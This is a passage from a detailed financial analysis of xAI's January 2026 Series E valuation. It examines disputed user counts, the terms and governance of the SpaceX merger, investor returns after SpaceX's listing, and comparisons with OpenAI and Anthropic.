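SpaceX did not feature these user numbers prominently in its filing. The SEC's staff repeatedly asked why it did not present monthly active users as a measure of performance, according to *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026), which examined the SEC's letters to SpaceX about its drafts. The first letter alone contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of stock market listings. SpaceX also revised its definition of monthly active users between its confidential draft of March 30 and the public version of May 20, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026).

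The SEC's questions probably led SpaceX to define its users more carefully, but SEC staff do not check the count, and the auditor examined only the financial statements. The user numbers are still more trustworthy than the January claim, because SpaceX defined them and published them in a legal filing.

### What could explain the missing 80 million

Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since 520 million rounds to 500 million, not 600 million. The different end dates don't explain much of it either, because a 30-day count ending on January 6 would share 24 of its days with the one ending on December 31.

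xAI may have used a looser definition. People can see some posts on X without logging in, and SpaceX leaves these visitors out unless they have an account. Adding 80 million of them would close the gap. A longer period would also raise the total, because SpaceX counted 1.3 billion accounts over twelve months, but a company could not honestly call the result "monthly". If "apps" in xAI's statement meant only mobile apps, its count should have been lower than SpaceX's, which also includes web browsers.

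Double counting could also account for the whole difference, if xAI added X's users to Grok's without removing the people who used both. If 80 million of the 89 million Grok users also used X, that sum would be exactly 600 million.

Automated accounts probably explain little of the gap, though they may inflate both numbers. They would explain it only if SpaceX had removed about 80 million accounts that xAI had included, and SpaceX mentions no such step in its definition of users. SpaceX acknowledges in its definition of daily posts that the total may include posts from AI-managed accounts. One person with three X accounts may also count as three users, because the duplicate check SpaceX describes compares X with Grok.

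xAI may instead have picked its best month. SpaceX published counts for only two dates, which don't rule out an earlier peak of 600 million. But a single good month would not easily explain why, according to Sacra, X was still reporting 600 million monthly users in February 2026, between the dates of SpaceX's counts of 520 million and 550 million.

xAI most likely reused an old number. Social Media Today reported that X had repeatedly claimed 600 million monthly users over the previous two years, and xAI then used the same figure for X and Grok together. A real count would have changed over two years, as SpaceX's own count did when it rose by 30 million in three months. The earlier claims are also evidence against double counting as the origin of the number, because X was already using it when Grok was new and had few users to add.

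xAI reused the number, but it is unclear whether it was ever correct. X may once have had 600 million registered users, or the figure may have included visitors without accounts from the start. SpaceX's filing has no user counts from 2024 to settle this.

### What outsiders can measure

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires X to publish its average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The law counts people who see content on a platform even if they have no account, and it lets platforms leave out bots. The EU count is therefore broader than SpaceX's because it includes visitors without accounts, but it covers only 27 countries. Using it to estimate a worldwide total would require knowing what share of X's users live in the EU. If X listed registered users and other visitors separately, their ratio would be more useful, because it would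 show whether visitors without accounts could plausibly account for the gap of 80 million.

Research firms such as Sensor Tower typically estimate how many people use an app from samples of phones and app store data. Barchart's *Why Grok Could Be a Reason to Stay Away* (2026) reported Sensor Tower's estimates for April and May 2026, which put Grok's monthly users down 5 percent from the previous quarter and its downloads down 22 percent from a year earlier. The analyst Kara Lee also noted a dip in the use of X.

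These estimates don't contradict the growth that SpaceX reported, because they cover the following two months. They may also miss people who use Grok inside X, who could be the majority of its users. They are better evidence of whether Grok's app is growing or shrinking than of Grok's total number of users. Still, they suggest that an investor should not have assumed that Grok would keep growing by 31 percent a quarter.

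When the round closed, 42neurons' newsletter item *xAI raises $20B in Series E* cited reports that Grok had 30 million monthly users after gaining 5 million in December. It did not name the reports or explain how users were counted, so this is weak evidence. The figure could still be consistent with SpaceX's 89 million if it covered only Grok's own app and website. In that case, about two-thirds of the people SpaceX counted as Grok users used it only inside X. Double counting would then be a less likely explanation for the 600 million, because adding those 30 million to X's users would give at most 550 million.

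Newer totals are scarce. SpaceX (2026) gave no user count for X or Grok in the prepared remarks on its August earnings call. In November, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) still cited the March number. That month, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users. This figure can't be compared with the 117 million because it covers a single product and counts only people who pay for it and use it every week.

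### How much investors paid per user

xAI's valuation per user depends heavily on who counts as a user. The table uses the pre-money valuation of $230 billion because the money raised in the round played no part in attracting those users. The last row uses the roughly 1.9 million paying users that Chowdhry reports.

| Users counted | Number | Valuation per user |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's January claim | 600 million | $383 |
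| SpaceX's count for December 31 | 520 million | $442 |
| Those who used Grok's AI features | 89 million | $2,584 |
| Paying users | 1.9 million | About $121,000 |

Using 600 million users instead of 520 million lowers xAI's valuation per user by 13 percent, while counting all of X's users instead of only Grok's lowers it by 83 percent. The combined count would therefore have misled an investor trying to value the AI business far more than the extra 80 million users would have.

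Birchall presented the $230 billion valuation to investors in November, before the 600 million claim became public, so the public claim did not set the price. He may have shown investors the same figure of 600 million users, or a proper breakdown that xAI kept private.

The $442 figure would be useful for comparing xAI with another social network that counted users the same way. But it counts someone who reads a few posts a month the same as someone who relies on Grok at work. It is also a poor guide to income. The AI segment's 2025 revenue came to about $6 for each of the 520 million users, so investors were paying the equivalent of 72 years of revenue at that rate. Despite their large audience, X and xAI had combined revenue in the first quarter of 2026 that was about a third lower than Twitter alone had once earned in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*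 (2026).

The $2,584 figure has the opposite fault, because it is right only if X was worth nothing apart from its Grok users. Musk valued X's shares at $33 billion in the March 2025 merger. If X was still worth that much in January, the remaining $197 billion comes to about $2,200 per Grok user. Doubling X's value to $66 billion would still leave more than $1,800 per user.

Whether $2,200 is too much depends on how many users will pay and how much it costs to serve them. Chowdhry reports that subscriptions to Grok and X brought in about $365 million in 2025, or roughly $190 for each paying user. If all 89 million Grok users had paid that much, subscriptions would have earned about $17 billion a year, and the $230 billion valuation would have been 13 or 14 times that revenue. But only about one in 270 of the 520 million users paid.

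Even paying users may not be profitable. Musk called Grok Bot's costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue, Osmonbekov reported. An AI model uses computing power for every answer, so a heavy user can cost more than the subscription brings in. This is less of a problem for a social network, which shows posts by other users.

Both figures also leave out customers such as the AI companies that rent xAI's computing capacity. SpaceX attributed $1.6 billion of the AI segment's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to new contracts for that capacity. An investor who bought Series E shares because of xAI's data centers could have been right about the company even if Grok had gained no users.

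## What the SpaceX merger and stock market listing say about the price

SpaceX bought all of xAI less than four weeks after xAI announced its Series E. The takeover was a poor check on xAI's valuation, because Musk controlled both companies and the deal reused the Series E price. Takeovers are usually a good check on a startup's valuation, since the buyer has to pay for every share and not just a few new ones. SpaceX's listing in June brought in outside buyers, but they were paying for rockets and satellites as well as Grok.

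### The terms of the merger

SpaceX paid almost entirely in shares. Pakistan Today's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) cited a person familiar with the deal, who told Reuters that for each xAI share, investors would get 0.1433 of a SpaceX share and some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash instead. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

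Those valuations came from unnamed sources, but the terms of Musk's stock award confirm the ratio between them. xAI had promised him stock at valuation milestones from $213 billion to $1,313 billion. The SpaceX filing shows that after the merger the milestones ranged from $1,065 billion to $6,565 billion. Both ends of the range rose exactly fivefold, and the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation is also five times xAI's $250 billion.

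SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors that shares in the merged company would be priced at $527, according to Harici's *SpaceX acquires xAI for $250 billion*. Dividing the Series E price of $75.46 by about $527 gives the merger's exchange ratio of 0.1433. The merger therefore kept xAI's valuation from January. The difference between $230 billion and $250 billion is the difference between the pre-money and post-money valuations of Series E.

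The new valuation in the deal was SpaceX's. Harici gives its previous valuation as $800 billion, from a secondary sale, in which existing shareholders sell their stock to other investors. At $800 billion, a SpaceX share would have been worth about $421, and xAI's investors would have received about 0.179 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share instead of 0.1433. They got a fifth less SpaceX stock than the two companies' most recent prices implied. At $421 per SpaceX share, the stock they received for each xAI share was worth about $60.

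The dollar figures in an all-share deal are partly arbitrary, as they were when xAI took over X. The cash option makes the $75.46 price somewhat less arbitrary, because SpaceX spent $2.9 billion at that price, but that was only about 1 percent of the deal. SpaceX may also have been willing to overpay a little to keep xAI's staff happy.

### Who set the exchange ratio

Three days before the listing, US senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay it (Warren, 2026). Her letter quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who wrote that Musk "set the relative valuations himself" and told the boards and shareholders afterwards. Warren argued that this gave Musk an opportunity to inflate xAI's price and carry the inflated price into the listing.

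Companies often protect themselves in such a deal with a fairness opinion, a letter in which an investment bank states that the price is fair to shareholders. SpaceX and xAI did not get fairness opinions or consult all their investors, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026). The deal was the largest takeover on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000, according to a Reuters story carried by the Oman Observer.

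SpaceX and xAI used separate law firms for the merger, with Gibson Dunn representing SpaceX and Sullivan & Cromwell advising xAI (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). Lawyers draft the agreement and advise directors on their duties, but they don't certify that the price is right.

In its disclosures about deals with insiders, SpaceX mentions the merger but does not explain how the ratio was set or who approved it. The company did not plan to adopt a written policy for directors to review such deals until it listed its shares, four months after the merger.

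Like Musk, Antonio Gracias had interests on both sides. He sat on SpaceX's board, and his firm, Valor, had invested in both companies. An investor who owned 1 percent of each would own 1 percent of the merged company whatever the ratio, so such investors had little reason to object to it. The ratio mattered most to people who owned stock in only one of the two companies, and nobody has shown that anyone negotiated for them.

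Warren showed that Musk could have inflated xAI's price, but not that he did. Fidelity and Baron had apparently paid the same $75.46 a share in the previous few weeks, and the exchange ratio gave xAI's investors less SpaceX stock than the last valuations implied. If xAI was overpriced, it was already overpriced in the Series E.

Some Series E investors may have seen the merger coming. Reuters reported on the talks the week before the deal, and xAI was still selling Series E stock in January. Any investors who expected the merger were partly paying for SpaceX shares. However, Birchall had already presented the valuation to investors in November, so late buyers did not set the price.

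### The case for the merger and the case against it

Supporters of the deal stressed money and infrastructure. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argued that it made possible more financing for AI research and perhaps solar-powered data centers in space. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) noted that SpaceX would gain an AI partner for its own plans, but described the data centers in space as coming "someday, at least".

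Borrowing did become cheaper after the merger, since SpaceX soon replaced xAI's and X's expensive loans with a bridge loan at less than half the interest rate. Banks charged less because they could now count on SpaceX's satellite income if xAI failed. Part of the saving came at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders, who took over much of the risk that xAI's lenders had previously earned high interest for bearing.

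The form of the merger should have limited the danger to them, because xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX and kept its own debts. Gary Simon, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, told Reuters that in such a deal the target's old liabilities do not necessarily become the parent's (Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* (2026)). An analyst at the research firm CreditSights told Teslarati that the structure also made the merger very unlikely to put xAI in default on its loans. But SpaceX gave up much of this protection within weeks by repaying xAI's loans with money it had borrowed itself. It also guaranteed the rent on xAI's chips.

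Critics saw the merger as a rescue of xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasted SpaceX's successful business with xAI's debts and scant revenue. Marcus, in *Four theories about the SpaceX - xAI merger*, called the deal "a kind of bailout". He also doubted that data centers in space required a merger, since the two companies could have set up a joint venture. Silverman (2026), in *Why Elon Musk’s Latest Mega Merger Is Little More than Vaporware*, thought both companies were overvalued.

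xAI had just raised almost $20 billion when it merged with SpaceX in February 2026, so "bailout" is too strong a word for the deal. But at its pace of spending, that money would have lasted about a year at best. On its own, xAI would soon have had to raise far more money or sharply scale back what it was building.

The companies' 2025 results allow a rough check on the ratio. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, and the adjusted figures below also exclude some other costs, such as pay in shares. Roth's *SpaceX IPO* takes these figures from the filing.

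| 2025 | Rockets and satellites | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in the merger | $1,000 billion | $250 billion |
| Revenue | $15.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 65 | 78 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $7.8 billion | −$1.2 billion |

xAI and X brought in 17 percent of the combined revenue, and their owners received about 20 percent of the merged company. On revenue alone, the ratio looks ordinary. On earnings it looks generous to xAI, because all of the profit came from the other side. A buyer could justify it only by expecting xAI to grow much faster than SpaceX's satellite internet business, whose revenue had itself risen by half in 2025.

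### Why the accounts contain no new appraisal

If SpaceX had bought xAI from an unrelated owner, accounting rules would have required it to record the $250 billion price in its books. It would have had to estimate the fair value of xAI's chips, software, brands and contracts, and count the rest of the price as goodwill. An auditor would then have examined those estimates.

Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, just as he had controlled both xAI and X when they merged, so xAI's assets kept their old book values (historical cost, less depreciation). Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika* presents this as a way for SpaceX to bypass an independent valuation. It did have that effect, but companies under common control can't choose to record the assets at fair value instead.

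The $250 billion therefore does not appear on SpaceX's balance sheet. The whole group, including xAI and X, had assets of $92.1 billion at the end of 2025. This included $11.8 billion of goodwill, nearly all of which was already there a year earlier, before either merger. PwC's audit opinion is good evidence of what xAI owned and owed, but it does not support the merger price.

### The complaint about xAI's departed founders

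On June 16, four days after SpaceX listed, SOC Investment Group wrote to the SEC about omissions from SpaceX's filing. SOC advises pension funds with ties to labor unions and owns no SpaceX stock. In May, it had asked the SEC to examine SpaceX's accounting for its deals with Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Financials Flagged as Concern to SEC by Advocacy Group* (2026).

Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes the June letter, in which SOC pointed out that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and that Musk had written in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SpaceX's filing mentioned neither. SOC argued that these events should have prompted SpaceX to consider an impairment test, and said the filing did not discuss one.

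Impairment is a significant, unexpected fall in the value a company can recover from an asset. The company must then reduce the asset's value in its books and report the difference as a loss, as X did with the Twitter brand in 2023.

SOC had grounds for asking, since under US rules the loss of key staff can make a goodwill test necessary. But the founders left after December 31, the date of the annual accounts, so any resulting loss would belong in the 2026 accounts. At most, the departures could have been mentioned in the annual accounts as a later event.

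A large write-down was also unlikely. A goodwill test compares what a business is worth with its value in the books, and SpaceX carried xAI at its old cost. Even if all $92.1 billion of the group's assets had belonged to the AI segment, the segment's value could have fallen by more than 60 percent from $250 billion before SpaceX had to record a goodwill loss. The lack of a write-down is therefore no evidence that xAI was still worth $250 billion. Single assets, such as a brand, are tested separately and can still be written down.

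The complaint about disclosure is stronger. People buying shares in June would have wanted to know that most of the founders had left and that Musk thought the company needed rebuilding. They could not have learned either from SpaceX's general warning that integrating acquired businesses is complex. The departures also matter to the Series E price, because investors in January were paying partly for a team that had mostly left by April.

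SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, and no later reply has come to light. The SEC declined to comment. On July 13 it published its correspondence with SpaceX about the review before the listing. Those letters can't include a response to the complaint, which was sent afterwards, but they might show whether the SEC had raised impairment itself. The main topics that Usvyatsky and McKenna list include user numbers, revenue, tax, the useful life of equipment and whether SpaceX should report its AI business in more detail, but not impairment. One of the many individual comments may have mentioned it.

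### What Series E investors earned

Epstein (2026) reported in *Public Company, Private Control* that SpaceX sold about $75 billion of stock at $135 a share before trading began on June 12. SpaceX had split each share into five in May, so each pre-split share that xAI's investors received in the merger was worth $675 at that price. They had received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, which made one former xAI share worth $96.73, 28 percent more than the Series E price.

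| Date (2026) | SpaceX share price, after the split | Value of one former xAI share | Gain on $75.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 (merger) | $105.32 | $75.46 | 0% |
| June 12 (listing price) | $135.00 | $96.73 | 28% |
| June 17 | About $200 | About $143 | About 90% |
| October 28 | $145.23 | $104.06 | 38% |
| November 27 | $127.44 | $91.31 | 21% |
| December 4 | $132.01 | $94.58 | 25% |

The June 17 price is from Stan's *SpaceX's soaring stock makes acquisitions cheaper* (2026), which reported a rise of nearly 50 percent in five days. Few Series E investors are likely to have sold at that price, because early investors usually agree not to sell for some time after a listing. The October and November prices are from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). The last row is based on EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17*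 (2026), which put the shares at $134 before trading opened on December 7, up 1.51 percent from the previous close.

Series E investors had thus gained about 25 percent in roughly eleven months. Tesla, which had invested $2 billion, held SpaceX stock worth about $2.5 billion. People who had bought SpaceX shares at the $800 billion valuation had gained 57 percent, since their shares had cost about $421 each and were worth about $660 on the same basis.

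### Why the listing does not price xAI

From February 2, a Series E investor owned a small stake in the combined company. Rockets and satellites made up four-fifths of its value, according to the valuations used in the merger. The gain since then could have come from any part of the company.

The merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. At $135 a share, it was worth about $1.6 trillion, excluding the money raised in the listing. The table shows xAI's implied share of that total under different assumptions about the value of the rest of the company.

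| If rockets and satellites were worth | xAI was worth |
|---|---|
| $1.0 trillion, as in the merger | $600 billion |
| $1.28 trillion | $320 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $250 billion |
| $1.6 trillion | Nothing |

The listing price is consistent with every row. Series E investors could have made their 28 percent even if xAI had turned out worthless, as long as SpaceX's other businesses had gained enough value to make up for it.

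The AI business also changed after January. Anthropic signed its contract for computing capacity in May, and days after the listing SpaceX confirmed that it would buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion in stock. The latest share prices may also reflect a possible merger with Tesla. Faridi (2026), in *SpaceX And Tesla Merger Could Be Finalized By Year-End*, reported on December 2 that the two companies were negotiating one. Musk would again be on both sides of the deal, but both companies now have market prices, so shareholders could check the exchange ratio against them.

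### What analysts thought the AI segment was worth

Several analysts have valued SpaceX's businesses separately. They disagree so widely that their estimates can't settle whether $250 billion was a fair price.

Morningstar, an investment research firm, gave one of the lowest valuations. It put the satellite and launch businesses at $611 billion and added $170 billion for AI, for a total of $62 a share, according to SentiSense's *A Billion Dollar Gap*. At that price, a former xAI share would be worth about $44, 41 percent less than Series E investors paid.

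*When Unicorns Fly*, by Owens, Sharma and colleagues, describes Morningstar's method as probabilistic. The analyst estimates what the business would be worth in several possible futures and averages the results, weighting each by its probability. A one in ten chance that the AI segment will be worth $1.7 trillion, and a nine in ten chance that it will be worth nothing, would also produce $170 billion. The figure is therefore compatible with a small chance of enormous success, and slight changes in the probabilities move it a lot.

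Morningstar's estimate implies that Musk overvalued both companies by a similar proportion, so the exchange ratio in the merger was about right. AI makes up 22 percent of Morningstar's total, close to the 20 percent of the merged company that xAI's owners received.

Fortune (2026) reported that Keith Snyder, an analyst at the Center for Financial Research and Analysis, attributed 71 percent of SpaceX's valuation to xAI. With SpaceX trading at about $2 trillion, that would be $1.4 trillion, more than eight times Morningstar's figure. But Snyder was working backwards from the market price, not recommending the shares at that price, and said he could get near $2 trillion only by assuming "almost comical growth for AI". His 71 percent is best read as a measure of how much AI would have to contribute to justify the market price.

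Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley came to nearly the opposite conclusion in August. He forecast sales and EBITDA for the space and satellite businesses and found that they alone supported almost all of SpaceX's share price, according to Webull. An investor would then be getting the AI segment nearly free, though Jonas did not necessarily think it was worthless, since he considered the shares cheap. Morgan Stanley was also a lead underwriter of the listing, which is a reason to treat his optimism with some caution.

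| Source (2026) | Method | Value of the AI segment |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, February | Series E price | $250 billion |
| Morningstar, June | Average of possible futures | $170 billion |
| Snyder, June | Working back from the market price | About $1.4 trillion needed |
| Jonas, August | Valuing the other businesses first | Little or nothing needed |

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thought a valuation of $1.8 trillion for SpaceX was too high, particularly because xAI needed so much capital (Malik (2026), in *Musk-Altman Rivalry Could Become A 'UFC Match' Funded By Shareholders*). In Snyder's calculation, by contrast, the AI business was the main reason investors would pay so much for the group.

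The analysts also disagree about the rest of SpaceX. Morningstar valued the rockets and satellites at $611 billion, while Jonas's analysis implies they are worth close to the $1.9 trillion at which the whole company was trading. That gap of well over $1 trillion is several times xAI's Series E valuation, so subtracting the value of the other businesses from SpaceX's market value can't produce a usable price for xAI.

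## How the valuation compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

In January 2026, many news reports compared xAI's $230 billion valuation with $500 billion for OpenAI and $183 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's figure was four months old, and investors were already negotiating to buy its shares at a valuation of $350 billion. The older figure made xAI look like the second most valuable of the three companies.

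### Where the January figures came from

Valuations are comparable only if they date from about the same time, because the share prices of these companies were doubling within months. They must also be all pre-money or all post-money. The kind of deal affects the price too. Companies usually sell new shares as preferred stock, while employees usually resell common stock, which tends to fetch less. In public trading, many more buyers set the price, but it can swing widely within a day.

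| On January 6, 2026 | Deal behind the figure | Shares sold | Pre-money | Post-money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff share sale, October 2025 | Existing | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| xAI | Series E, January 2026 | New | $230 billion | $250 billion |
| Anthropic | Series F, September 2025 | New | $170 billion | $183 billion |

OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares in October 2025. OpenAI issued no shares and received no money, so its pre-money and post-money valuations are the same.

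Anthropic itself announced its $183 billion valuation and said it was post-money. *Anthropic stock*, a page on the private-share marketplace Forge Global, shows that the round raised $13 billion, nearly all of it at $140.97 a share.

The press was therefore comparing xAI's pre-money valuation with Anthropic's post-money one. Using post-money valuations for both increases xAI's lead from 26 percent to 37 percent. Using valuations from the same date has a much larger effect, because it puts Anthropic ahead.

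### Anthropic's price had already risen

On November 18, 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. RTTNews' *Microsoft And Nvidia Deals Push Anthropic Toward A $350 Bln Valuation* (2025) cited a source close to the deal who put Anthropic's valuation "in the range of" $350 billion, though the round was not final. The Wall Street Journal reported xAI's $230 billion valuation the same day.

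On January 7, the day after xAI's announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to raise $10 billion at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, and the investment firm Coatue were expected to lead the round. It closed on February 12 at $30 billion, three times the planned size, and valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Subtracting the new money gives $350 billion, the same pre-money valuation reported in January.

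The usual comparison applied a stricter standard to Anthropic than to xAI. A journalist who counted only completed deals could defend using $183 billion for Anthropic in early January, since Forge Global lists no sale of new Anthropic shares between September and February. But the $230 billion for xAI also came from reports about talks in November. At the prices investors were agreeing to that winter, xAI ranked third, and Anthropic was worth about 52 percent more on either basis.

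Anthropic's November valuation is open to the same objection as Nvidia's investment in xAI, because the investors were also suppliers. As part of the deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, twice what Microsoft and Nvidia together planned to invest. But GIC and Coatue, which led the February round at the same valuation, were not selling Anthropic chips or computing.

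Liquidation preferences don't distort the comparison with Anthropic much. According to Forge Global, Anthropic's preferred stock carried the same kind of preference as xAI's Series E, so the preferences inflate both companies' headline valuations in a similar way.

xAI had been ahead less than a year earlier. In March 2025, Musk valued xAI without X at $80 billion, while Anthropic raised money at $61.5 billion. Over the next eleven months, Anthropic's share price rose from $56.09 to $259.14, or 4.6 times, while xAI's roughly doubled.

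### Valuation compared with revenue

xAI's pre-money valuation was 72 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.6 billion, according to figures from its prospectus in Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. At $350 billion, Anthropic was therefore valued at 76 times its revenue, so xAI looks slightly cheaper.

However, Anthropic was growing much faster. Its revenue rose 12-fold in 2025, according to Reuters figures in Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, while the AI segment's rose 22 percent. A company that grows 12-fold in a year earns far more in December than in January, so its annual total is a poor measure of its size at the end of the year. AI companies therefore often report run-rate revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

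The table uses the pre-money valuations at which xAI sold new shares in January 2026, Anthropic in February and OpenAI in March.

| | xAI and X | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | $230 billion | $350 billion | $730 billion |
| Revenue for all of 2025 | $3.2 billion | $4.6 billion | About $13 billion |
| Valuation divided by 2025 revenue | 72 | 76 | 56 |
| Run-rate revenue | $3.3 billion | $14 billion | About $20 billion |
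| Valuation divided by run-rate revenue | 70 | 25 | 37 |

The run-rate figure for xAI and X is the AI segment's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 multiplied by four. Anthropic's is from February 2026, and OpenAI's is from the end of 2025. OpenAI's figures are the least reliable, because it has not published audited accounts. The $20 billion figure comes from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, and the $13 billion figure comes from press reports.

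For each dollar of current revenue, xAI's investors paid nearly three times as much as Anthropic's and about twice as much as OpenAI's. A company can inflate its run rate by basing it on its best month, but Anthropic's later revenue exceeded its $14 billion run rate. That rate equals about $1.2 billion a month, and Anthropic averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, for a total of $16.2 billion.

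Most of the AI segment's revenue came from X, so the multiple for Grok alone was much higher. SpaceX doesn't publish separate accounts for Grok, but almost all of the segment's 2024 revenue came from X, and the total rose by about $0.6 billion in 2025. If X's revenue did not change, the whole increase came from Grok. Without X's $33 billion, xAI's valuation was $197 billion, or roughly 340 times Grok's estimated revenue.

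The estimate depends on how X's revenue changed in 2025. If it fell by $500 million, Grok's revenue was about $1.1 billion and the multiple was around 180. But Chowdhry's figure of $365 million for all subscriptions to Grok and X suggests that Grok may have earned less than $0.6 billion, though that figure excludes what software developers pay for access to the models. To match Anthropic's multiple of 76, Grok would have needed revenue of about $2.6 billion in 2025.

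### The case that xAI deserved its price

SpaceX itself made the fullest case for xAI, in its filing. It was trying to sell shares, so this is advocacy.

SpaceX's main argument is that xAI builds data centers unusually fast. xAI brought the first group of chips at Colossus online in 122 days and the first at Colossus II in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark, cited by SpaceX, of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. The comparison is somewhat unfair because xAI put Colossus in an existing factory shell, while the benchmark is for building on empty land. Even so, the two sites together provided about one gigawatt of computing power within two years. Speed is worth money because chips lose value as better ones come out, and a company can't train models while it waits for a building.

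SpaceX also argues that X gives Grok an advantage. Grok can draw on about 350 million posts a day, and X puts it in front of hundreds of millions of people. This probably helps with questions about the news, but much of the money in AI has come from other uses. By September 2025, four months after its full release, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had run-rate revenue of over $500 million. That is close to the estimate for Grok's total revenue that year.

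Posts on X are of little use for teaching a model to program. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained an option to buy the coding company Cursor, and SpaceX said in the filing that it expects Cursor's data to improve Grok's training.

Musk's record of raising money, a third reason to pay more for xAI, gave the company no advantage over its two main rivals. Fundraising matters because a company that spends this much is worth little if it can't keep raising money. Investors had paid about $40 billion for xAI's preferred stock by February 2026, but OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round that March, and Anthropic raised $95 billion between February and May.

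SpaceX also estimated that the AI market could be worth $26.5 trillion. Even if that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit as much as xAI, so the estimate isn't a reason for investors to pay more for xAI per dollar of revenue.

### The case against

Bloomberg had stressed xAI's low revenue, and Damodaran had stressed its need for capital. Very few of xAI's users paid. SpaceX itself warned investors that the AI business was "in a relatively early stage" and that its strategy was still developing.

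The analyst Craig Moffett argued in October 2026 that SpaceX's spending on data centers would pay off only if the company found customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX didn't disclose its AI customers' industries in its quarterly filing, EconoTimes reported. Moffett was judging the later expansion, not the January valuation, but his concern also applies to Series E investors, whose money helped build the data centers.

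Anthropic, like xAI, is spending heavily. Dina reported that Anthropic had committed to $518 billion of computing, most of which it could not cancel. A month later, Tully (2026) put its commitments at $441 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, possibly using a different definition. Either sum is more than ten times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its pace in the first half of 2026.

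The two companies' losses were also similar in proportion to their revenue. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge. The other $8 billion was about $1.70 for each dollar of revenue. The AI segment's operating loss was about $2 for each dollar, although the two measures of loss differ slightly.

The stronger objection is that xAI's revenue was hardly growing. Anthropic was gaining customers fast enough to pay for much of the computing it had ordered, while xAI's investors had to assume that customers would come once its data centers were running. Anthropic later became the first big customer for those data centers.

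### What Anthropic pays for xAI's data centers

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. According to the filing, Anthropic can use about 325,000 Nvidia chips, along with storage and networking, and pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The fee was lower in May and June while the capacity was being added. After the first three months, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

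The full fee is $15 billion a year, almost five times what the whole AI segment earned in 2025. That is about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.27 an hour if the chips run continuously.

Anthropic's annual fee is strong evidence that xAI's data centers were worth more than they cost. Anthropic rents only part of the capacity, but the fee equals 57 percent of the AI segment's $26.5 billion in capital spending from the start of 2023 to March 2026. That total may leave out some chips that arrived later or had not yet been paid for. Adding all $7.1 billion of SpaceX's unpaid equipment bills at the end of 2025 lowers the share to 45 percent.

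By comparison, xAI's subsidiary pays Valor about 25 percent of the cost of its equipment each year. xAI can therefore charge at least 1.8 times as much per dollar of equipment as it pays. Some of the difference covers electricity, buildings and staff, which Valor doesn't provide. Anthropic will probably pay the rest to avoid waiting for its own data centers, which supports SpaceX's argument about speed.

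The agreement still supports only a small part of xAI's valuation:

| If the agreement lasts | Total fees | Share of $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| About six months, the minimum | $5 billion to $7.5 billion | 2% to 3% |
| Three years | Up to $45 billion | Up to 18% |
| Three years, discounted at 10% a year | Up to $39 billion | Up to 16% |

The last row adjusts for money paid in 2029 being worth less than money paid today. All three rows are before costs, so the profit would be much smaller. The remaining 80 percent or more of the valuation would have to come from Grok, X, further rental contracts, or whatever the data centers earn after 2029.

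The agreement also raises some doubt about demand for Grok. If it had been growing as fast as demand for Claude, xAI would have had good reason to keep the chips, even if SpaceX is right that it has enough capacity left to train and run its own models. Renting 325,000 of them to a direct competitor suggests that Anthropic could earn more from them than xAI. The agreement is encouraging for investors who bought Series E shares because of the data centers, but not for those who expected Grok to beat Claude.

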